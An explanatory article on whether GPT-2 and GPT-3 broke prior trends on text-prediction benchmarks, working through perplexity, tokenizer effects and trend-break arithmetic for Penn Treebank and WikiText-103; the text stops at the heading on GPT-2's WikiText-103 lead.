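# Whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 broke prior trends on language modeling benchmarks

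## Background: the two models, how text prediction is scored, and what breaking a trend means

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. Both are language models, which assign probabilities to the next piece of text given the text before it. Both set records on benchmarks, or standard tests, of text prediction, mostly without training on the benchmarks' own data. Scores on these benchmarks had been improving for years before 2019, so whether the models broke the trend depends on how much better their scores were than the earlier rate of progress would have produced by the same date. The answer varies with the benchmark, with which earlier models make up the trend, and with whether one plots progress against time or against the amount of computation used in training.

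### GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of neural network in which the prediction at each position can draw on all the positions before it, up to a fixed limit. It has 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues say they built its training data, WebText, from web pages linked on the discussion site Reddit. They kept only links that users had given at least three points, as a rough sign that the page was worth reading. They removed Wikipedia because many benchmarks draw on it. After cleaning, WebText held about 8 million documents and 40 GB of text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. Radford and colleagues also trained three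 smaller versions. They found that even the full-size model underfit WebText, meaning that its predictions were still improving when they stopped training.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 has almost the same design as GPT-2 and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the units of text a model processes. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single byte. About 60% of the training text came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and 22% from an enlarged WebText. The rest came from two collections of books and from English Wikipedia, which was repeated more than three times during training. Including Wikipedia made GPT-3 harder to test, because a good score may reflect memorization if the benchmark's test text is in the training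 data, a problem called contamination. Brown and colleagues therefore left out four Wikipedia-based benchmarks that had been used to test GPT-2, along with a fifth, the One Billion Word Benchmark, much of which was also in the training data. They had tried to filter overlapping text out of the training data, but a bug let some of it through, and retraining would have cost too much.

### Loss and perplexity

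The basic measure of text prediction is cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that a model gives to the text that actually occurs. For a text of N words, with p standing for the probability the model gave to each word before seeing it:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(word 1) + ln p(word 2) + … + ln p(word N)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

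perplexity = exp(loss)

If a model gives the three words of the text "the cat sat" probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91. Their average is the loss, 2.30 nats per word, and the perplexity is exp(2.30), or 10. The model did as well on this text as one choosing among ten equally likely options at every word. Confident errors raise perplexity sharply. If the model had given "sat" a probability of 0.0002 instead of 0.02, perplexity would have been 46.

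Some benchmarks score characters instead of words. They report bits per character, which is the loss per character with logarithms to base 2; one bit is 0.69 nats. Both perplexity and bits per character suit only models that work through a text in order. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, documentation from a company that distributes AI models and software, notes that perplexity is not well defined for models such as BERT, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. BERT was among the best-known language systems when GPT-2 appeared, but it is not in the perplexity records.

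Most papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss in nats per word, so comparing gains in points is misleading. A fall from 100 to 90 and a fall from 20 to 10 are both ten points, but the first is a gain of ln(100/90), or 0.11 nats per word, and the second is a gain of ln(20/10), or 0.69 nats. The typical probability of the correct word (the geometric mean over the text) rose by 11% in the first case and doubled in the second. A given gain in nats always corresponds to the same ratio of perplexities, and so to the same improvement in prediction, whatever the starting perplexity. Measuring progress in points exaggerates early gains, when perplexities were high, relative to later ones.

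Measuring loss in nats also has a limitation, because nobody knows exactly how low loss can go. It cannot reach zero, since some of any text is unpredictable even to an ideal reader. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* notes that it is hard to tell how good a score is without knowing the best possible value. Reducing loss by a tenth of a nat may be harder near the minimum than far above it. If so, a late jump is more impressive than its size in nats suggests, but we cannot calculate how much more without knowing the minimum.

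### Scoring a model that reads fragments of words

Older benchmarks average the loss over words, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict tokens. Their tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. Suppose it splits "sat" in the example into two tokens, with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.5. Their product is still 0.02, so the total log probability of the text is still −6.91. Dividing by four tokens instead of three words gives a loss of 1.73 and a perplexity of 5.6. The perplexity has almost halved, although the model predicts the text exactly as well as before.

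The remedy is to keep the total and change the divisor:

perplexity per word = exp(−total log probability / number of words)

To score GPT-2, Radford and colleagues divided the log probability of each dataset by its length in the benchmark's usual unit. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019), which describes a larger Nvidia model patterned on GPT-2, gives the counts for one test, WikiText-103. The test text has 245,566 words by the benchmark's count, which includes punctuation marks, and 270,329 fragments by *Megatron-LM*'s. Because there are 10% more fragments than words, a model with a perplexity of 20 per word would have a perplexity of 15.2 per fragment.

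Such mistakes can outweigh real differences. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) compared two methods of choosing the fragments. The new method lowered perplexity per token on the test text by 12.3%, from 323.7 to 283.9, but lowered bits per character by only 0.9%. Part of this gap arises because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a 12.3% fall from that level is only a 2.3% fall in loss. Most of the rest arises because the new method cut the text into slightly more fragments, each a little easier to predict.

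Papers disagree on how well per-word conversion makes models with different tokenizers comparable. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) treats a common word count as enough for a meaningful comparison, with one small flaw. A sentence can be split into fragments in several ways, but the tokenizer produces only one, and the score leaves out any probability the model gives to the others. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) says the conversion reduces the bias between tokenizers but does not eliminate it. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) argues that per-word figures are valid only between models that share a tokenizer and vocabulary, because the vocabulary changes the result. That objection matters most when someone credits a gain to a new network design. If the question is only whether a system predicted a text better than any before it, the tokenizer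 can count as part of the system, and the omitted probability makes the GPT models look slightly worse than they are.

Scores also depend on how a long test text is divided. GPT-2 can take in only 1,024 tokens at once, so it has to process a long text in sections. If the sections do not overlap, it must predict the first words of each with almost no preceding context. Hugging Face ran the second-largest GPT-2 on a Wikipedia test both ways. Perplexity was 19.4 with separate blocks and 16.4 with a window that moved forward 512 tokens at a time, a difference of 0.17 nats from procedure alone. These figures are per token, so their closeness to the 19.9 per word that Radford and colleagues published is partly coincidental. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) adds that using separate blocks systematically favours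 models that can take in more tokens at once.

The formatting of the benchmark text also affects the score. Benchmark files often have detached punctuation, split contractions and a placeholder in place of rare words, none of which looks like ordinary writing. The placeholder occurs only 26 times in all of WebText. Radford and colleagues wrote reversible programs that undo much of this formatting before the test, which improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points.

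### Zero-shot and few-shot testing

Models were usually trained on a benchmark's training set and then scored on a separate test set from the same source. GPT-2 was tested without this training. In text prediction, a zero-shot test is one where the model has not been trained on the benchmark's data and its prompt (the text it receives at the start) contains no worked examples.

Brown and colleagues distinguished four settings for tasks that have questions and answers. In fine-tuning, researchers continue training the model on thousands of labelled examples, which changes its weights. In a few-shot test, the weights stay fixed and the prompt contains several solved examples, typically 10 to 100, as many as fit into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. A one-shot test has a single example, and a zero-shot test has only an instruction. They introduced these terms partly because "zero-shot" had been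 used loosely. Radford and colleagues had put pairs of English and French sentences into the prompt when they tested GPT-2 on translation, and still called the approach zero-shot. The distinction mostly doesn't apply to plain text prediction, because a running text has no separate examples to show the model. Brown and colleagues therefore tested GPT-3 on Penn Treebank, the one traditional benchmark of this kind they kept, only in the zero-shot setting. The few-shot setting does matter for LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage.

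Comparisons between the GPT models and earlier record holders are therefore uneven, because each side had an advantage. The earlier models were trained on text with the same subject matter, style and odd formatting as the test, while GPT-2 first encountered these in the test itself. But GPT-2 was trained on far more English. Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, a small benchmark made from Wikipedia articles, have training sets of only one to two million tokens. WebText is several thousand times larger, and GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens are at least 150,000 times as many. Many of the names and phrases in the test will be missing from a million words of training text, however well the model is designed.

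How this balances out varies by benchmark. Radford and colleagues reported large gains on the smallest datasets, but GPT-2 fell well short of the record on the largest, the One Billion Word Benchmark. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the improvement came from extra training text, although they also blamed that benchmark's shuffled sentences. Copying explains little of GPT-2's success. They searched WebText for eight-word sequences from six common test sets and found 3.2% of them on average, compared with 5.9% in the test sets' own training sets.

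The unevenness also makes the phrase "state of the art", meaning the best published score at a given date, ambiguous. It can refer to the record among models trained only on a benchmark's own data or the record among models trained on any data. Biderman and colleagues similarly point out that many benchmarks were designed for models fine-tuned on a known training set, and that it is unclear how valid they are for models trained on the open web.

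### Measuring a break in a trend

The most developed method for deciding whether a technology broke a trend comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in the history of ships, bridges, explosives, telegraphy and other fields to judge how likely such jumps are in AI. The investigation defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. A jump of 10 to 100 years is moderate, and one of 100 years or more is large.

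AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked case. If the last record stood at 600 units five years ago, progress had been running at two units a year, and a new device reaches 800, then 200 units amount to 100 years of progress. Five years have passed, so the device is 95 years ahead of its time. Subtracting the elapsed years means that a field which stands still for a century and then catches up all at once has no discontinuity. For text prediction, the gain is the drop in loss:

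gain = ln(previous perplexity / new perplexity)

years ahead = (gain − earlier rate × years elapsed) / earlier rate

The part in brackets is the gain beyond the trend, in nats, and the earlier rate is in nats per year. Because both use the same unit, the result is the same whether nats are counted per word or per character, as long as the choice is consistent, but this is not true of perplexity points.

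Suppose that the record perplexity on an invented benchmark fell from 80 to 60 over four years, a gain of 0.29 nats, or 0.072 a year. One year later, a new model scores 45. That is another 0.29 nats, or four years of progress in one year, so the model is three years ahead of the trend. To be ten years ahead, it would have needed a perplexity of about 27.

By the standards of AI Impacts, then, a three-year lead is not a discontinuity. Its thresholds suit records that go back generations. LAMBADA and WikiText-103 both date from 2016 and were less than three years old when GPT-2 appeared, so a three-year lead would be longer than either benchmark's history. Finding a ten-year jump on either one would require extending the trend to more than three times its observed length. AI Impacts partly guards against this by requiring at least two earlier data points, and by calling a discontinuity robust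 only if a researcher judges the earlier trend clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it. It found no jump of more than ten years in either of its two AI cases, which were chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won a major competition in 2012.

The formula's result depends on choices about its inputs, including the scale. On a linear scale, the invented benchmark had been improving by five points a year, and a fall of 15 points puts the new model two years ahead instead of three. AI Impacts therefore checked AlexNet's error rate on linear, logarithmic and inverse scales, and reached the same verdict on all three. But the tonnage of Royal Navy ships shows eleven moderate discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 when compared with a linear or exponential trend, and none when compared with a steeper, hyperbolic curve.

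The start date of the trend can matter more. AI Impacts uses the average rate of progress between the first and last points of a period that a researcher selects. If the record on the invented benchmark had stood at 64 halfway through the four years, progress would have slowed in the second half, and a trend starting at the halfway point would put the new model almost eight years ahead. If the halfway record had been 78, progress would have sped up, and the same calculation would put the model just over one year ahead. The endpoints and the new model are identical in both cases. Testing details matter too, because at rates this low, the 0.17 nats that Hugging Face gained by moving the window differently would equal more than two years of progress.

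The size of a lead also depends on which class of models forms the baseline. Suppose the record of 60 belonged to models trained only on the benchmark's small training set, while a model with access to outside text had reached 50 at the same time. At the same earlier rate of progress, the lead over that stronger model would be only about half a year. Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3's Penn Treebank score with the best earlier zero-shot score, which was GPT-2's. The comparison is fair, but one model from fifteen months earlier is not enough to define a trend.

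A trend can also be plotted against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, instead of time. A new model then breaks the trend if its loss is lower than its compute would predict. Brown and colleagues found that loss across their own models followed a power law, a curve on which multiplying compute by a given amount always cuts the loss by the same factor, with at most a slight departure at the largest sizes. If a developer suddenly uses far more compute than anyone before, the resulting model can lie exactly on such a curve and still be years ahead of the trend over time.

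## Penn Treebank: the clearest jump, on a very small dataset

Penn Treebank is the only traditional text-prediction benchmark with published scores for both GPT-2 and GPT-3, and both models beat the earlier trend on it. Compared with the trend in records from 2014 to 2018, GPT-2 came about a year and a half early and GPT-3 about four and a half years early. With other defensible baselines, GPT-3's lead ranges from about two years to nearly eight. Much of the jump came from a change in training data, because the earlier record-setting models were trained on less than a million words of newspaper text.

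### The dataset

The original Penn Treebank is a set of English sentences that linguists annotated with their grammatical structure. *Multi-cell LSTM Based Neural Language Model* (2018) traces the text to 2,499 stories sampled from three years of the Wall Street Journal. Language-model researchers ignore these annotations and use a simplified version of the text that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues prepared around 2010. NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a public list of benchmark records, gives the size of this version as 929,000 words for training, 73,000 for validation (choosing a model's settings) and 82,000 for testing, which is about the length of a novel.

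The simplified version is all in lower case, has almost no punctuation, and replaces every number with the letter N. It keeps only the 10,000 most frequent words and replaces the rest with a marker. If we write RARE for that marker, the invented sentence "The Quillfeather plant didn't ship 1,200 orders, it said" becomes "the RARE plant did n't ship N orders it said". *FRAGE* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2018) reports that 4.8% of words, or about one in 21, are outside the vocabulary.

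These changes make the text easier for a model trained on it, because the model never has to predict an unfamiliar name, only that some rare word comes next. A model trained on ordinary web pages does not have this advantage.

### The record from 2014 to 2020

Before neural networks took over, a common method was the five-gram model, which estimates a word's probability from how often it followed the previous four words in the training text. *genCNN* (2015) reports a perplexity of 141.2 for a five-gram model on this benchmark. In 2010 Mikolov and colleagues introduced a recurrent network for the task. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. The later record holders were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), recurrent networks that retain information over longer stretches of text.

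*Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) showed how to apply dropout to LSTMs. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorize a small training set. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) reports a perplexity of 78.4 for Zaremba's large model and reduces it to 73.4 with a different form of dropout. Researchers did not always know the current record. Six months after the Zaremba result, *genCNN* claimed to beat the state of the art with a perplexity of about 116.

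Progress continued by similar means. HyperAI's leaderboard, *Language Modelling On Penn Treebank Word*, lists a 2016 model by Hakan Inan and colleagues at 66.0. In 2017 Stephen Merity and colleagues reached 57.3 with an LSTM that used several regularization techniques, such as dropout, to discourage memorizing. Later that year Zhilin Yang and colleagues reached 54.44 by having the network combine several probability distributions at each word. Gong and colleagues modified Yang's model to handle rare words better and scored 53.31.

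The published records are lower than these figures because researchers also let their models adapt during the test. Merity and colleagues added a cache, which raises the probability of words that have occurred recently. Yang's group and Gong's group used dynamic evaluation, which Mikolov and colleagues had proposed in 2010. The model predicts a stretch of test text, trains on it, and then predicts the next stretch, so its weights change throughout the test, but it never trains on a word before predicting it. Dynamic evaluation lowered Gong and colleagues' perplexity from 53.31 to 46.54, a gain of 0.14 nats per word, or about a quarter of all the progress between 2014 and 2018. OpenAI tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 with fixed weights.

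| Date | Result | Perplexity without adaptation | Best perplexity | Best loss (nats per word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Zaremba and colleagues | 78.4 | 78.4 | 4.36 |
| December 2015 | Gal and Ghahramani | 73.4 | 73.4 | 4.30 |
| November 2016 | Inan and colleagues | 66.0 | 66.0 | 4.19 |
| August 2017 | Merity and colleagues | 57.3 | 52.8 | 3.97 |
| November 2017 | Yang and colleagues | 54.44 | 47.69 | 3.86 |
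| September 2018 | Gong and colleagues | 53.31 | 46.54 | 3.84 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 35.76 | 35.76 | 3.58 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 20.50 | 20.50 | 3.02 |

The table leaves out some rival results. For instance, HyperAI lists one at 46.34, slightly better than the 46.54 that Radford and colleagues used as the record when testing GPT-2. The difference is 0.004 nats, which doesn't affect what follows.

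### How far ahead of the trend

None of these papers calculates a lead in years. The figures below are new arithmetic on the published scores, using the discontinuity formula from the Background. Between September 2014 and September 2018, the record fell from 78.4 to 46.54:

earlier rate = ln(78.4 / 46.54) / 4 years = 0.130 nats per year

GPT-2 appeared five months later, when the trend would have produced a further gain of 0.054 nats:

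GPT-2's gain = ln(46.54 / 35.76) = 0.263 nats

years ahead = (0.263 − 0.054) / 0.130 = 1.6

GPT-3 appeared 20 months after the Gong result, when the trend would have produced 0.217 nats:

GPT-3's gain = ln(46.54 / 20.50) = 0.820 nats

years ahead = (0.820 − 0.217) / 0.130 = 4.6

GPT-2 accounts for 1.6 years of that lead. GPT-3 added the other 3.0 years by improving on GPT-2 by 0.556 nats in fifteen months. Neither model reaches the ten-year lead that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. To be ten years ahead in May 2020, a model would have needed a perplexity of about 10.

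The result depends on the choice of earlier trend:

| Earlier trend | Rate (nats per year) | GPT-2's lead (years) | GPT-3's lead (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores, September 2014 to September 2018 | 0.130 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Best scores, starting in December 2015 | 0.166 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Best scores, starting in September 2010 | 0.139 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Scores without adaptation, 2014 to 2018 | 0.101 | 3.4 | 7.6 |

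The 2010 starting point is the five-gram score of 141.2, on the assumption that this was the score to beat when Mikolov and colleagues introduced their network. The last row ends with a 2018 model by Sho Takase and colleagues, which NLP-progress lists at 52.38, slightly better than Gong's 53.31. This row is arguably the fairest because it compares only fixed-weight models. But dynamic evaluation was a legitimate way to predict the text better, so it should count if the question is simply how good the best available prediction was.

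Starting the trend in November 2017 would produce much larger leads, because the record improved by only 0.024 nats in the ten months before Gong and colleagues' paper. At that rate, GPT-2 would be almost nine years ahead and GPT-3 about 26. Two results ten months apart are too few to define a trend, but the slowdown seems to have been real. Among models trained on Penn Treebank alone, NLP-progress lists a best score of 44.8 in 2019 and 42.9 in 2022, both with dynamic evaluation, so progress had fallen well below 0.13 nats a year. If the old approach was already nearing its limit in 2018, extending its earlier rate to 2020 overestimates what it would have achieved, and 4.6 years understates GPT-3's lead.

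### A 2019 model with outside training

Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-2 but left out a model from April 2019 that had trained on both outside text and Penn Treebank. In *Language Models with Transformers*, Wang, Li and Smola (2019) started with BERT, which had trained on books and Wikipedia, and altered it to predict words from left to right. They added LSTM layers, froze some of the original layers and continued training on Penn Treebank, using an automated search to choose among designs. The version built on the larger BERT scored 31.34, apparently much better than GPT-2.

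Taken at face value, this result reduces GPT-3's gain over the best earlier model from 0.56 to 0.42 nats. At the 2014 to 2018 rate, GPT-3 would be 2.2 years ahead of Wang's model, compared with 3.0 years ahead of GPT-2.

But 31.34 is a perplexity per word fragment, while Radford and colleagues converted GPT-2's score to a perplexity per word, so the comparison isn't fair. Wang and colleagues defend it in a footnote because GPT-2 also reads fragments, but elsewhere they decline to compare their results with word-level ones. *Language Models with Transformers* also shows how much the unit matters. When Wang and colleagues retrained Yang's LSTM with BERT's fragments in place of whole words, its perplexity fell by 17.8 points, which they attribute to the change of vocabulary.

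That experiment allows a rough conversion from perplexity per fragment to perplexity per word. Yang's LSTM scored 54.44 per word, and Wang's version with BERT's vocabulary scored 38.04 per fragment. If both predicted the text equally well, the text has ln(54.44)/ln(38.04), or 1.10, fragments per word. Applying that ratio to 31.34 gives a perplexity of about 44 per word, which is better than Gong and colleagues' result but worse than GPT-2's. The two versions may not have predicted the text equally well, since using fragments could have improved the LSTM's predictions. Even so, GPT-2 has the lower perplexity per word as long as the text has at least 4% more fragments than words. GPT-2 was probably still the best model on this benchmark when GPT-3 appeared.

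Public records blur this distinction. The leaderboard *Language Modelling on Penn Treebank (Word Level)* ranks Wang's model first, directly above models scored per word, and notes only that it used extra data. Forecasters had a similar problem. On the website Metaculus, the community prediction for the question *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019?* was 39.6. The question resolved at 50.1, even though GPT-2 had scored 35.76 in February of that year. The 50.1 matches the best 2019 score for a single model with fixed weights and no outside training text.

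### Barnett's smaller estimate

In 2021, Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasting questions about AI, estimated a smaller jump than 4.6 years. Based on his own chart of Penn Treebank scores, he thought ordinary progress would have reached GPT-3's score in another one or two years. He called GPT-3 a discontinuity, but not a very shocking one. One objection was that perplexity is the wrong thing to extrapolate, but that doesn't address whether his estimate is right.

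Including GPT-2 in the prior trend is enough to reproduce his figure. The trend from September 2014 to GPT-2 in February 2019 is 0.178 nats a year, which puts GPT-3 1.9 years ahead. Measuring in perplexity points, which understates late gains, gives a similar result even without GPT-2 in the trend. The record fell by 8.0 points a year from 2014 to 2018, which puts GPT-3 1.6 years ahead.

Leaving GPT-2 out of the trend makes more sense if the question is whether OpenAI's two models together departed from the field's earlier progress. Including it helps answer whether GPT-3 should have surprised someone who had already seen GPT-2. On the trend that includes GPT-2, GPT-3 came roughly two years early, although a single model accounted for half of the improvement in that trend's last two years.

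More exactly, GPT-2 supplied 43% of the gain since the Inan result of November 2016, and a third of the gain since 2014.

### Why a small training set held earlier models back

Most of the 10,000 words in the vocabulary are rare in the training text. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common word occurs 1/n as often as the most common one. If Penn Treebank followed the law exactly, the 5,000th most common word would occur about 19 times in the training text and the 10,000th about nine times, which is too few for a network to learn much about how to use the word.

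Gong and colleagues examined this problem in networks trained on other, larger collections. A network adjusts its internal representation of a word mainly when the word occurs, so the representations of rare words stayed close to their random starting points. The nearest neighbours of a rare word were mostly other rare words with unrelated meanings. To fix this, they trained a second network to tell rare words from common ones by their representations, and trained the language model to make the two indistinguishable. On Penn Treebank the method improved the record from 47.69 to 46.54, or 0.024 nats. GPT-2 improved on that result by more than ten times as much.

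A small training set also limits the size of the model, because a large network can memorize the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to the test. Wang and colleagues saw this when they adapted BERT. Its test perplexity was 67.43 when they trained all of its layers, and 34.47 when they froze some layers and added LSTM layers. When they doubled its depth with new transformer layers, perplexity rose to 425. All three scores are per fragment, so they are comparable. The record-holding LSTMs of 2017 and 2018 had 22 to 24 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2.

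The transformer design gave no advantage by itself on Penn Treebank. NLP-progress lists Transformer-XL, which held records on several larger benchmarks before GPT-2, at a perplexity of 54.52, about the same as Yang's similarly sized LSTM without dynamic evaluation.

Outside text was not enough either. Radford and colleagues trained four sizes of model on WebText:

| Parameters | Penn Treebank perplexity | Gain per doubling of size (nats) |
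|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 65.85 | |
| 345 million | 47.33 | 0.21 |
| 762 million | 40.31 | 0.14 |
| 1,542 million | 35.76 | 0.12 |

The smallest model was far worse than the record of 46.54 and only about level with the Inan result from 2016, although it had five times as many parameters as the best LSTMs and several thousand times as much training text. The second-smallest model fell just short of the record, and only the two largest beat it. A plausible explanation is that unfamiliar subject matter and formatting put the web-trained models at a disadvantage, and only the largest could use the extra text well enough to make up for it.

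GPT-3 fits the pattern of diminishing returns in the table. It is 114 times as large as GPT-2, or nearly seven doublings, so its gain of 0.556 nats is about 0.08 per doubling. OpenAI also changed the training data between the two models, so size does not account for all of the gain. But the increase in scale was large enough that explaining the gain does not require a sudden improvement in method.

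### How formatting and word counts affect the score

Radford and colleagues undid benchmark formatting with reversible programs called de-tokenizers. A de-tokenizer can rejoin "did" and "n't", for example, but it cannot recover the missing numbers or rare words, because the file no longer contains them. Each cleaned-up text corresponds to exactly one benchmark text, so the probability GPT-2 gives to the cleaned-up text can be used as the probability of the benchmark text. Radford and colleagues describe de-tokenizing as a simple form of domain adaptation, meaning an adjustment to a new kind of text. It does not change the model's weights.

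If the gain of 2.5 to 5 points from de-tokenizers holds for Penn Treebank, GPT-2 would still have set a record without them, but with a score between 38.3 and 40.8 and a lead of 0.6 to 1.1 years instead of 1.6. Whether to apply this adjustment depends on what the test is meant to measure. The odd formatting comes from how researchers prepared the file, and a model that handles it badly is not necessarily worse at predicting English. But the earlier models had to use part of their training to learn the same conventions.

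The word count is another source of uncertainty. Gong and colleagues count 78,669 words in the test text, while NLP-progress lists 82,000, probably because Gong and colleagues leave out end-of-line markers. If OpenAI used one count and earlier researchers used the other, the mismatch would change GPT-2's loss by about 4%, or 0.15 nats. That is more than a year of progress at the earlier rate, and it could increase or reduce GPT-2's lead. It is small compared with GPT-3's total gain of 0.82 nats.

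### Use of the benchmark since 2020

OpenAI made Penn Treebank its main text-prediction benchmark for GPT-3 because the dataset predates the modern internet, which Brown and colleagues argue kept it out of the training data. Age alone is weak protection, since anyone can put old text online. *Multi-cell LSTM Based Neural Language Model*, for example, used a copy that came with Chainer, a free programming package. However, Brown and colleagues also checked their benchmarks for overlap with the training data, and they report that Penn Treebank was unaffected.

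The benchmark remained useful for experiments with small models, which take little compute to train on it. *Learning Architectures from an Extended Search Space for Language Modeling* (2020), published in the same month as the GPT-3 paper, used it to search automatically for better recurrent networks. One of the search methods in its comparison had produced a 23-million-parameter model with a perplexity of 55.5, far behind GPT-3 but reasonable for a network of that size without outside data. *Explicit Word Density Estimation for Language Modelling* (2024) still called Penn Treebank the standard dataset for evaluating language models. Its baselines were LSTMs from 2017 and 2018, whose published scores it could not reproduce exactly because the underlying software had changed.

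Researchers have also used the test text to measure how much compression worsens a large model's predictions. *Any-Precision LLM* (2024) reports perplexity per token and splits each rare-word marker into five characters. This is fine for comparing versions of one model, but the scores do not belong in the record series. If 4.8% of the words each become five tokens and every other word stays whole, the text has 19% more tokens than words. GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 per word would then equal 12.6 per token.

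*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) combined Penn Treebank scores with WikiText results to estimate how quickly training methods improved between 2012 and 2023. Competition for the best Penn Treebank score, though, has largely faded. In *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model*, Barnett (2021) asked forecasters to predict the record at the end of 2024. The community forecast was 19.9, barely below GPT-3's 2020 score, and Metaculus annulled the question when it closed.

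## WikiText-103: a small step for GPT-2 and no published score for GPT-3

GPT-2 narrowly beat the record on WikiText-103, a benchmark made from Wikipedia articles. It lowered perplexity from 18.3 to 17.48, a gain of 0.046 nats per word, and arrived almost exactly when the earlier trend would have reached that score. A Facebook model five months earlier and an Nvidia model seven months later each produced a gain about ten times as large. GPT-2 beat the record by much more on WikiText-2, which has the same test articles but a training set one-fiftieth the size. OpenAI published no score for GPT-3 on either benchmark because GPT-3's training data included Wikipedia.

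### The dataset

*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity et al., 2016) introduced the WikiText datasets as a more realistic alternative to Penn Treebank. Larger datasets existed, but they had restrictive licences or shuffled sentences, and a model cannot learn to use earlier paragraphs from shuffled sentences. Merity and colleagues took the 28,595 articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured", removed sections that were mostly lists, and replaced mathematical formulas with a marker.

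WikiText-103 has 103 million words of training text, over a hundred times as many as Penn Treebank. Its test set is 60 whole articles, averaging about 4,100 words each. The text keeps its capital letters, punctuation and numbers. A marker replaces words that occur fewer than three times, but this affects only 0.4% of the text, compared with 4.8% in Penn Treebank. Models therefore have to predict many more names and technical terms.

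Long articles make some of these words easier to predict, because a word that has occurred once in an article is likely to occur again. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) gives the example of "tiger", which makes up 2.8% of the words on Wikipedia's page about tigers and 0.0037% of the words in all of Wikipedia.

### The record before GPT-2

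Grave and colleagues trained an LSTM that reached a perplexity of 48.7 on WikiText-103. Adding a cache of the last 2,000 words lowered it to 40.8. In the same month, *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network that takes a fixed number of preceding words as input instead of carrying forward a summary of everything before. The best version scored 37.2.

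Two more records came in March 2018. The recurrent network in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) scored 33.0 after 12 hours of training on a single graphics processor (GPU). *Fast Parametric Learning with Activation Memorization* (Rae, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) reached 29.2 with a method for learning rare words faster. When a word has occurred only a few times in training, the network copies its internal state into the weights for that word. It switches to ordinary gradual training once the word has occurred often enough.

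| Date | Result | Training text | Perplexity | Loss (nats per word) | Gain over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Grave and colleagues | WikiText-103 | 40.8 | 3.71 | |
| December 2016 | Dauphin and colleagues | WikiText-103 | 37.2 | 3.62 | 0.09 |
| March 2018 | *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* | WikiText-103 | 33.0 | 3.50 | 0.12 |
| March 2018 | Rae and colleagues | WikiText-103 | 29.2 | 3.37 | 0.12 |
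| September 2018 | Baevski and Auli | WikiText-103 | 18.7 | 2.93 | 0.45 |
| January 2019 | Transformer-XL | WikiText-103 | 18.3 | 2.91 | 0.02 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | WebText | 17.48 | 2.86 | 0.05 |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | 174 GB, including Wikipedia | 10.81 | 2.38 | 0.48 |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Similar to Megatron-LM's | 10.21 | 2.32 | 0.06 |

The largest improvement before GPT-2 came from *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, 2018). This Facebook paper used a transformer with 247 million parameters to lower the benchmark's record from 29.2 to 18.7, an improvement of 0.45 nats. Its experiments with simpler versions show roughly where the improvement came from. A transformer that represented every word with the same number of values scored 24.92, already 0.16 nats better than the record. Another 0.19 nats came mainly from giving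 common words more values than rare ones, which makes the network less likely to memorize rare words, and from using the same values for reading and predicting words. The last 0.09 nats came from training on longer stretches of text and giving the model more preceding text during the test.

Transformer-XL, by Zihang Dai and colleagues, further extended the amount of preceding text a model could use. *Relational Memory Augmented Language Models* (2022) explains that an ordinary transformer's computation grows with the square of its input length, so researchers usually cut long articles into separate segments. The model then loses everything before the current segment. Transformer-XL stores its internal states from earlier segments and uses them when processing the next one, but training does not go back and adjust the stored states. Numbering positions within each segment would give the first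 word of every segment the same position, so Transformer-XL encodes positions relative to each other instead, as the survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) describes. Transformer-XL improved the record by only 0.02 nats, and this was the record GPT-2 had to beat.

### How far GPT-2 was ahead

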